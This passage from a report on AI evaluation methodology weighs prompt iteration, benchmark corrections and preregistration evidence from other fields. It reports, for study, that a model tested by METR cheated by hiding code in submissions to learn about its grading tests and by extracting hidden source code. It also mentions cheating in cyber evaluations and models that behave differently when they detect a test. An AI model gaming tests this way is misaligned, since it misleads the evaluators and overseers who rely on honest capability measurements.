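Overestimating a model's capabilities isn't always the cautious error in a safety evaluation, though. A developer might argue that it can safely release a new model because the model is barely more capable than one already on the market. If evaluators tried fifteen prompts on the old model and one on the new, they would make the gap look smaller than it is. They need to put similar effort into both models when comparing them this way.

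### The International Network's advice on iteration

In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts changes to prompts and rubrics when the purpose of the evaluation calls for them. For example, an evaluator who wants to measure the upper limit of a model's ability may need to change the prompt from run to run so that the model refuses less often or understands the task better.

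The Network says evaluators can give each model the prompt that suits it, since a badly chosen prompt reveals little about the model, but they should grade every model's answers by the same criteria. An evaluator who rewrites a rubric after seeing a new model's answers therefore has to regrade the old model's answers too.

The Network wants evaluators to record the reason for each change and its effect on the results. It also wants them to list the settings they tried and discarded, give the reasons for their final choice, and label each run's log as debugging, development or final testing.

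Records alone don't prevent overfitting, which here means tuning a prompt so closely to particular items that the improvement disappears on others. The Network calls tuning on the data that evaluators use for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It suggests dividing the items into three separate sets.

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
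| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Comparing prompts, settings and tools |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | One final score, after tuning ends |

Evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set while tuning. That way, they can change the prompt fifty times and still test the final version on items that played no part in choosing it, so revision is compatible with much of what strict advocates of preregistration want.

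Splitting the test makes the results less precise. If a model solves about 70% of a 500-item test, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 4 percentage points on the whole test and about 8 points on a quarter of the items. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tuning items usually matters more than their share of the test, so evaluators with a very large test can keep more of it for the final score.

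Debugging is harder to confine to one set, because a fault may first appear in the final run. The Network advises evaluators to look for faults throughout the evaluation and, when they find one, to decide whether to rerun the affected part and to document both the fault and their response. The common problems it lists include models exploiting loopholes, models behaving differently because they detect a test, and providers serving a degraded version of the model.

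To find such problems, the Network recommends reading transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". This is a sensible way to find bugs quickly, but an evaluator who reads mostly failures will find more reasons to raise the score than to lower it. The Network partly makes up for this by also recommending automated scans for cheating, which can find successes the model didn't earn.

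The guide doesn't formally cover agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, although the Network thinks many of the guide's practices apply to them. The three cases below come from such evaluations, where evaluators have more to fix and more ways to justify a change.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. It gives the model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and finds the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours.

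In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three different rules for scoring the cheating attempts.

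| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest result is at least 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

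METR had a standard rule before it saw these results, so a strict advocate of preregistration could use the first row, which would keep the result comparable with earlier ones. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting them as successes measures how well the model finds loopholes, which also matters for safety but isn't what METR set out to measure. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

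METR published all three numbers, so readers could see how much the result depended on the rule. If it had reported only 11.3 hours, the model would have looked slightly less capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had estimated at about 12 hours. Readers would have had no reason to suspect that treating the same transcripts differently gave a result in the hundreds of hours.

METR still had to say whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on judgment and on evidence from the developer than a measured time horizon would have. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation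 as robust formal oversight.

Other evaluators face the same scoring problem. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a routine check in which software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any scores. Cheating still counts as success if neither the software nor the staff flag it.

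### A corrected model of the same results

METR's second revision in 2026 concerned the statistics. METR fits a curve to each AI model's results, with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR intended to choose the h and β that made the observed results most probable. Its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with β², so it favoured shallower curves. For strong models, a shallower curve meant a longer 50% time horizon.

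METR removed the effect of the penalty on March 3, and recent models' 50% time horizons fell by up to 20%. Alexander Barry explained the mistake in a post later that month (METR, 2026). METR had seen the scores long before it made the change, but there is little reason to suspect that they motivated it, because a statistician could have objected to the penalty from the equations alone. METR also applied the correction to every model and recorded it in a dated list of updates.

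Barry then examined other choices that he considered reasonable. The table shows their effect on 50% time horizons.

| Alternative choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fit a differently shaped curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Use only tasks that aren't public | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Cap human task times at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models |
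| Correct for errors in the estimated task times | Perhaps 30% shorter for the strongest models, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

Most of these alternatives would make recent models look less capable, but the results generally stay within METR's wide confidence intervals. Barry presented the alternatives as checks on the published estimates. He thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis, often a factor of two in either direction.

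One of Barry's checks shows that a fixed formula can lower a model's score when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours but sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed the data so that it succeeded at all of those short tasks, its time horizon fell to 9 hours. The original failures had made the fitted curve shallow, so it dropped to 50% only at a longer task length. Without them, the curve could fall more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter one.

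An evaluator who discovers this after seeing the results has a good reason to change the formula, but she needs to choose the replacement without regard to which models it favours. Barry compared the candidate formulas by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A curve with the same steepness for every AI model did best. If METR switched to it for that reason, readers could check the comparison themselves.

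METR also has to revise the tasks because models become too capable for the existing ones to measure them well. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It calls the old and new versions Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 so readers can tell which results are comparable.

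### Checking only the failures

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a code change, called a patch, to fix it. Automated tests check whether the patch works. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from a larger collection to remove flawed ones.

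OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct patch that gave the function another name would fail.
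- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for other functions or fixes. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI had good reason to look at problems that a strong model kept failing, since overly strict tests would show up there. But these problems aren't a random sample, so the audit doesn't show that 59.4% of all 500 problems are flawed. It also provides no evidence about tests so lenient that wrong patches pass.

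Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and fails all 82 flawed ones. If an evaluator drops those 82, 418 problems remain and the score rises from 80% to 95.7% (400/418). Each exclusion is justified, but she has looked for errors only where correcting them would help the model. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores rather than rescoring its models on the remaining problems, partly because it also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training.

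*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) checked patches counted as successes and found that the benchmark ran only some of each project's tests. When the researchers ran the full set on patches from three coding tools, 7.8% of those previously counted as correct failed. They also looked for patches that passed every test but still behaved wrongly, and estimated that the two problems together had inflated success rates by about 6 percentage points.

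In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate tests for parts of the code that the original tests had missed. They then had it write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before (19.78%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth.

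The table applies these two error rates to the hypothetical model.

| What the evaluator corrects | Solved | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 500 | 80.0% |
| Overly strict tests only | 400 | 418 | 95.7% |
| Strict tests, and 7.8% of successes that were wrong | 369 | 418 | 88.3% |
| Strict tests, and 19.78% of successes that were wrong | 321 | 418 | 76.8% |

Depending on how many successes were wrong, the corrected score could be well above the original 80% or slightly below it. The last two rows aren't estimates for any real model, because the two error rates come from other systems' patches and stricter tests can reject some correct work. But they show that fixing one kind of error can make a score less accurate than fixing neither.

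An evaluator can avoid this by also checking a random sample of successes. If she reviews 100 of the 400 solved problems and finds 8 wrong patches, she can estimate that about 8% of the successes are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Reviewers should not know which model wrote each patch.

OpenAI looked for both kinds of error in its next audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company examined SWE-bench Pro within months of recommending it as a replacement in February. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems, which investigators and engineers then reviewed in depth. The engineers identified lenient tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the automated investigation put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

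### Rules for revision, fixed in advance

Critics can object that any change can be called iteration. An evaluator who dislikes a low score can call the next prompt "elicitation" and the next exclusion "debugging". A developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can stop revising early and claim that the remaining failures reflect the model's true limits. Both could still document every step, as the Network advises.

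The best reply is that evaluators can decide in advance which changes they will allow. Vaccaro's staged plans set such rules for pilots, and METR's 2024 guidelines set them for failures. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators develop their methods on one set of tasks, then run a separate test set. The guidelines also prescribe a different response to each kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do about it on the test set |
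|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and unrelated to ability | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the development tasks |
| Tradeoff: a fix here may do harm elsewhere | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of time | Fix it as if it were spurious, or leave it after dealing with the most important such failures in development |

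The guidelines also say when evaluators may stop developing. They must first deal with every spurious failure. They must also deal with all other major types of failure, or with the five most important causes if new types keep emerging after those. A third party can read the test transcripts and check that each remaining failure has an explanation that fits the rules. METR also recommends having another team try to improve the result significantly, which would expose an evaluator who had stopped too soon.

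These rules restrict evaluators much more than permission to "iterate as needed", but they leave room for judgment. Evaluators have to decide whether a failure is spurious after they have read it. Counting an ethical refusal as a success also assumes that the model could have done the task, which may be false. METR's rules deliberately favour higher scores. Evaluators can exclude a high score if the model has memorised the solution, but they need specific evidence. This approach suits a test of whether a model is dangerous, but it would be a poor way to support a product claim.

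METR said in 2024 that it hadn't yet run a full evaluation with this method and described its recommendations as informed guesses. It still separates development tasks from test tasks in its current time-horizon work, but that doesn't show that the whole set of rules works.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind an evaluation, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and halt development if they can't. The paper concedes that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a strict version of the rule could stop most frontier work. A milder version would still help readers by requiring a developer that reports a low score on a danger test to explain why it stopped trying to raise the score.

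Evaluators who have already seen scores can adopt rules like these for the rest of their work. They can define a spurious failure before reading the remaining transcripts, decide how many successes they will check, and name who will settle disputed cases. If they have to break a rule, they can report the result both ways, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

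## What studies of registered research have found

If early plans stop researchers from steering their analyses, registered studies should report fewer flukes, and so fewer positive results (those that support the researchers' hypothesis, usually at p < 0.05), than unregistered studies. Disclosure can replace a plan only if authors report what they changed. Readers also need to be able to see that a registration was late before they can discount it. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have studied these questions. The evidence for detailed plans is stronger than the evidence for registration alone, but both are weak.

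### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The largest difference between registered and unregistered research comes from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered before publication, and only 2 of them (8%) found such a benefit.

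One explanation is that investigators could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome showed a significant benefit. If investigators could have made that measure their main outcome, about half of the later trials could have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials compared treatments with tougher alternatives, but the share that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after).

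The registered trials in this sample are exactly the later ones, though, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, so a new treatment had less to add. The Institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they can't show that registration caused the fall.

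The study also counted a trial as registered if its investigators had registered it before publication, which could be years after the first patient enrolled. According to its tables, 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the ClinicalTrials.gov registry. Many of these 12 had probably enrolled patients before the registry opened, and none of the 12 found a significant effect on its main outcome. Either late registration restrained these investigators too, or something else did, such as the Institute's supervision. This makes it hard to use the study to argue that only early plans work.

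### Positive results in psychology

Scheel and colleagues (2021) checked whether the first hypothesis in each article was supported, in registered reports and in 152 ordinary psychology articles. According to a summary in *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), it was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

The 96% is hard to believe, because even if every hypothesis had been true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would have confirmed only about 80% of them. Part of the excess arose because Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as support. Researchers had probably also left many negative results unpublished, or kept analysing the data until the results turned positive.

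Early planning can't explain the whole gap of 52 points, because registered reports also come with guaranteed publication and early peer review, and authors may prefer the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Other evidence on registered reports has the same limits. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites an earlier count in which 60% of registered reports had null results, about five times the rate in ordinary articles. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and about equally creative.

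Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports so that they could study preregistration by itself. They matched each of 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The table shows their result alongside that of Scheel and colleagues and two other comparisons they summarise, by Toth and colleagues and by Schäfer and Schwarz in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*.

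| Study | What "registered" covers | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Preregistered studies and registered reports | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Preregistered studies and registered reports | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistered studies | 69% | 68% |

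The two figures in the last row don't measure quite the same thing, so their similarity doesn't show that ordinary preregistration does nothing. For each preregistered study, van den Akker and colleagues took the hypotheses from the plan and found the first published result that matched each one. The unregistered studies had no plan, so the researchers counted every result in the results section except technical checks and exploratory tests. Results sections contain many minor findings, which are probably negative more often than the main one. Counting them would make the unregistered studies look less positive and could hide a real difference. Van den Akker and colleagues acknowledge that counting minor findings lowered their estimate.

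The comparison is also imprecise. If 68% of results in unregistered studies are positive, the 99% confidence interval is consistent with a share of about 55% to 79% in preregistered ones. Preregistration could therefore have reduced the share of positive results by about 13 percentage points without this study detecting it.

The preregistered studies were also larger, with a median of 216 participants against 116, which complicates the comparison. Larger studies detect more real effects, which legitimately raises their share of positive results. Van den Akker and colleagues still found no difference when they adjusted for sample size, but they call this a crude test. They conclude that they have no convincing evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking and HARKing. Citing the study as proof that preregistration fails to prevent these practices overstates that conclusion.

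The study suggests that preregistered studies tend to be better prepared. In 55% of them, researchers had calculated how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others. Evidence on effect sizes is mixed. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median correlation of 0.16 in registered studies and 0.36 in unregistered ones. In the matched comparison, the medians were 0.28 and 0.30.

*Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies that looked for links between the brain and psychological traits. Only 26 mentioned a preregistration. Of those, 81% reported at least one significant link, compared with 97% of the rest. The exact difference is uncertain because there were so few preregistered studies, and the other studies may have found a link more often simply because they ran more tests.

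The other field is parapsychology, which tests for psychic abilities. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, note that it had a prototype of registered reports long before mainstream psychology did, and that these contained fewer significant results than traditional articles. The comparison is useful because, if psychic abilities don't exist, every significant result in the field is a false positive. In most of psychology, when registered reports contain fewer positive results, nobody knows how many of the missing ones would have been true.

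### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Economists often register a trial without saying how they will analyse it. The American Economic Association's registry asks for basic information, but researchers can choose whether to attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out their hypotheses and how they will test them. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) compared registration with and without a plan. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before they ended, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without.

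Brodeur and colleagues looked at results close to the 5% significance threshold. If nobody selects results, about as many should fall just short of the threshold as just beyond it. A surplus just beyond it suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses or that journals preferred significant results. Registered trials had almost the same surplus as unregistered ones. Among registered trials, these borderline results were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant when the researchers had attached an analysis plan.

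They also used a statistical model to estimate how much a result's chance of publication rose if it was significant.

| Trials | How many times more likely a significant result was to be published |
|---|---|
| Not registered before the trial ended | 1.67 |
| Registered before the trial ended | 1.65 |
| Registered without a pre-analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Registered with a pre-analysis plan | 1.38 |

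This is the best evidence that detail matters more than registration itself, but it has two weaknesses. The advantage near the 5% threshold disappeared when Brodeur and colleagues compared trials that had plans with unregistered trials, so trials with bare registrations may have been unusually bad, perhaps because some researchers registered only to satisfy a journal. They also thought of the analysis of plans after registering their own study, and they call it exploratory.

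Studies of registered research have found that many registrations were too loose to constrain researchers much. Some named an outcome as broad as "health outcomes", which would cover almost anything the researchers chose to report. About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention.

Requiring registration hasn't always changed published results. In an unpublished study cited by Brodeur and colleagues, Fang and Humphreys (2015) compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began to require registration. They found no change near the significance thresholds.

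### Researchers choose whether to register

None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to register or not. Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that researchers who preregister may be more junior, more conscientious or more concerned about good practice. Such people might report fewer false positives even without a plan. Researchers might also register mainly when they feel sure of the result, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Trials in the five most prestigious economics journals were also 25 percentage points more likely to be registered, and those journals may select results differently.

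Matching studies by topic and year, as van den Akker and colleagues did, removes some of these differences but can't remove differences in how conscientious the researchers are. A funder could do better by randomly choosing some of its grant recipients and paying only them to register detailed plans. Even then, positive results could fall either because registration reduced false positives or because it made researchers miss real effects. The funder would have to repeat the studies to find out which results were true.

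### Do researchers follow their plans?

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles came with 38 plans. The researchers excluded 11 plans, either because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan left out basic details, most often the statistical analysis. They compared the other 27 with the published studies.

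Two studies followed their plans fully, and a third disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one change that the authors hadn't fully disclosed. The most common changes were to the following parts of the plan.

| Part of the plan | Studies that disclosed every change | Studies with an undisclosed change |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Exclusion criteria | 5 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
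| Statistical analysis | 5 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Many of these changes were small. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake, and disclosed it. Other authors told Claesen and colleagues that they hadn't mentioned removing duplicate internet addresses because everyone does it. Claesen and colleagues didn't measure whether any change affected a conclusion, so their figures don't show how often researchers manipulated a result. They also didn't count a departure when a vague plan left room for doubt, so authors with precise plans were more likely to be found departing from them.

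The sample was small and came from the early years of preregistration in psychology, and researchers may have improved since. Claesen and colleagues cite a review by Heirene and colleagues of 20 gambling studies preregistered between 2017 and 2020. It found that plans became more specific over time and that researchers followed them more closely, but 65% of the studies still contained undisclosed changes.

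Medical researchers use the term "outcome switching" for reporting different outcomes from the ones in the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. Even though they accepted any declared change, they found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%).

Researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary outcomes in these trials. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, and declared only 13.7% of all the outcomes they added.

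The 87% includes trials with fairly minor faults, such as one missing secondary outcome. Thirteen of the 67 trials failed to report a planned primary outcome anywhere. Goldacre and colleagues didn't test whether the changes made treatments look better, but they cite a 2015 systematic review of eight studies that did. In those studies, switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

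Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT guideline, which requires authors to declare changes to a trial's planned outcomes, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that they use their own judgment about which outcomes to report.

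These findings count against relying on disclosure alone. The authors had a public plan that anyone could compare with their article, and most still didn't report all their changes to it. Goldacre and colleagues could find the omissions only because the plans existed. But registration without a checker didn't produce honest reporting, and checking was slow, at one to seven hours per trial.

### Trials registered late

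Rules that require early registration haven't made late registration rare. In the systematic review mentioned earlier, only 21% of clinical trials in 2013 had been registered prospectively. In economics, only 29 of the 83 trials that Brodeur and colleagues counted as registered were registered before they started. Since January 2018, the American Economic Association's journals have required authors to register field experiments before submitting them. Yet only 35% of the test results in those journals between 2018 and 2021 came from trials registered before they ended, though some of the articles may have been submitted before the rule took effect.

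Readers usually can't tell from an article that a study was registered late. According to Brodeur and colleagues, economists typically give only the registry's name and an ID number. Claesen and colleagues planned to record which psychologists had registered during or after data collection, but dropped the plan because it was infeasible. They recommend that authors state when data collection began, because readers need that date to interpret the registration's time stamp.

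There is little evidence on whether trials registered late produce different results. Brodeur and colleagues plotted the test results from the 29 trials registered before they started and also found a surplus just beyond the 5% threshold. This suggests that registering early does not by itself prevent the surplus, but 29 trials are too few to show how much timing matters. The 12 heart trials that probably registered late don't settle the question either, because they differed from earlier trials in many other ways.

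Brodeur and colleagues disclosed that they registered their own study late. They wrote the plan after collecting the test results but before recording which trials had been registered in time and which had a pre-analysis plan. They say they hadn't cleaned or analysed the data by then. This is roughly Level 2 on the PCI Registered Reports scale, because they had seen part of the data but not all the key variables. They are more cautious than most authors who register late, and ask readers to treat the whole study as exploratory because they can't prove that they did no analysis before registering.

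### A retracted paper on replication

A better test of registration would be to have other people repeat the experiments and see whether the registered findings hold up. *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to provide such a test. Four laboratories made 16 new experimental findings using what they considered the best current methods, including preregistration and large samples, and then tried to replicate them. They reported a success rate of 86%. In an earlier project that repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of the original studies had significant results, compared with 36 of the repeats.

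The Center for Open Science announced that these practices "are indeed associated with high replicability". Its executive director, Brian Nosek, led one of the laboratories. Other researchers soon repeated the claim. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' attitudes to preregistration, cited the paper as evidence that preregistration and similar practices can drastically increase the replication rate.

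Even if every figure was right, the study couldn't show what effect preregistration had, because all four laboratories used the same set of practices and there was no comparison group without them. The high success rate could have come from the large samples, or from a choice of effects that were easy to replicate.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, who also led the simulations of data-dependent tests described earlier, raised a different problem in a critique they sent to the journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*. The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024, according to Jessica Hullman's statistics blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The paper's authors had written that they preregistered the analyses. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), they had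 not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the paper's title. The notice also lists incomplete reporting, misstatement of the hypotheses the overall study was meant to test, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

The problem was in the overall study, which combined the results of 16 separate experiments. A plan for each experiment doesn't specify how researchers will measure replicability across all of them. They might count significant results, compare the sizes of the original and repeated effects, or pool the data, and each method can give a different success rate. If they choose a method after seeing the results, readers can't treat the overall rate as a confirmatory finding, even if the laboratories planned each experiment carefully.

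The authors included some of the best-known advocates of preregistration, so the mistake is unlikely to have come from not knowing the rules. The case shows why a statement that a study "was preregistered" should name the analyses it covers. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by registering each of twelve benchmarks but deciding how to combine them into a headline safety score only after seeing the results.

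### Applying the findings to AI evaluation

All of these studies concern people or patients, and some of their findings fit AI evaluation better than others. Detailed plans should matter in AI evaluation too, since a vague plan leaves an AI evaluator as much freedom as it leaves an economist. Undisclosed changes are also likely to be common, since AI evaluators have more settings to change than psychologists do, but they would be easier to find. If an evaluator registers the prompt, model version and time limit in a fixed format, a script can compare them with the run log in seconds. Readers would then know which changes to ask about, though the script couldn't judge whether a change was justified.

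The evidence on late registration of medical trials applies poorly to AI evaluations. Investigators who register a trial late may still be waiting for its main outcome, or may not know which patients received the drug, but an AI evaluator may already have every score. Even if late registration turned out to work well in medicine, that would be little evidence that it works for AI evaluations.

The share of positive results is also a poor measure for AI evaluations, many of which test no hypothesis. A developer may want a high score on a coding benchmark and a low one on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers could instead adapt Brodeur and colleagues' method and look for a surplus of scores just below the thresholds at which developers would have to add safeguards. They would need many evaluations with published thresholds to tell a surplus from chance.

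AI evaluators could, however, run the randomised experiment that the other fields lack. Organisers could give forty teams the same model and test items, and choose twenty at random to register a detailed plan before their first run. All forty would report a score, and the organisers would run each team's chosen specification on held-out items. If the registered teams' scores fell less on the new items, registration would have reduced the exaggeration. A third group could register after seeing 200 scores, which would test late registration.

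## What AI guidance asks for and what developers and evaluators publish

Until someone runs an experiment like that, AI evaluators have to rely on guidance that draws on other fields and on experience testing models. Most of this guidance is voluntary, and an evaluator can follow much of it without recording a dated plan. Published scores also tend to lack basic settings, so readers are unlikely to notice if a plan changed.

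### Guidance for evaluators

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, on January 30, 2026. NIST calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It wrote the guide mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems, and took comments until March 31. In July, the International Network's guide still linked to AI 800-2 as a draft.

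*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from Princeton University researchers, goes through the draft's practices one by one. The right-hand column below adds what each practice could do for a reader who suspects that early results influenced a score.

| Practice in the draft | What it could help a reader judge |
|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.2: define the objective and select benchmarks that meet it | Whether the test suits the stated question |
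| 2.1: design the protocol and document its settings | Which prompt, number of attempts and other settings produced the score |
| 2.3 and 2.4: track results over time and debug the evaluation | Whether the evaluator found faults, and when |
| 3.1: analyse the results and their uncertainty | How much of a difference could be chance |
| 3.2: share details and data, possibly including results for each item and transcripts | Whether the grader marked the answers correctly |
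| 3.3: qualify the claims | How far the evaluator thinks the result applies |

An evaluator who follows these practices in order chooses her objective and protocol before she runs the test. This removes some of her freedom, especially if she decides at the start whether to measure a model's average or best performance. She can't then present a lucky maximum as the measure she always intended. But following this order doesn't by itself give outsiders a dated record. For that she would need a further step, such as submitting her plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting data, as PREP-Eval has evaluators do.

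The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to put more weight on reliability, and asked for several runs of every task rather than registration. Their reasons also help explain how much an evaluator can gain by rerunning a test and keeping the best score. Two models may both average 70% on 100 tasks, but one always fails the same 30 while the other has a 70% chance of solving each task on any run. The first model scores 70% every time, while the second model's score varies with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the best of its five runs will on average be about 5 points too high. A reader can't tell these models apart from a single score, but easily could from the results for each task and run.

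Princeton University's letter also describes a correction to a test that had faulty answer keys. The researchers used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, to test whether AI agents could tell when they were likely to fail. Some keys marked correct work as wrong, which made rightly confident agents look overconfident. When the researchers used a checked subset without the known errors, almost all the agents' scores on this measure improved. Because they removed the same tasks for every agent, they had much less room to favour one agent than an evaluator who checks only her own model's failures.

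*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, has a wider scope than the NIST draft. It collects suggestions for benchmark tests of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and for uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something. The suggestions cover design, implementation, execution and documentation, and are meant to make evaluations reproducible and their conclusions valid. They are not binding, although the intended readers include companies that the EU AI Act requires to evaluate their models.

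The Act applies these duties to general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Developers who sign it agree to define levels of risk in a safety framework and to use them to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. This makes it harder to move a pass threshold after an unwelcome score. It does less to stop a developer from choosing a favorable prompt or harness, because a model can pass with one and fail with another under the same threshold.

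STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, instead helps readers of a finished report understand how the evaluators did the test. An evaluator who chose her items after seeing scores could describe that choice fully, and readers could then discount the result, but they would have to rely on her account of how she chose the items.

NIST has since turned to uplift studies. On November 24, 2026, it published a second draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that now also appears in the name of the NIST centre responsible, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Registration is more practical for uplift studies than for most benchmarks because researchers have to recruit people and can't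 quickly repeat the experiment.

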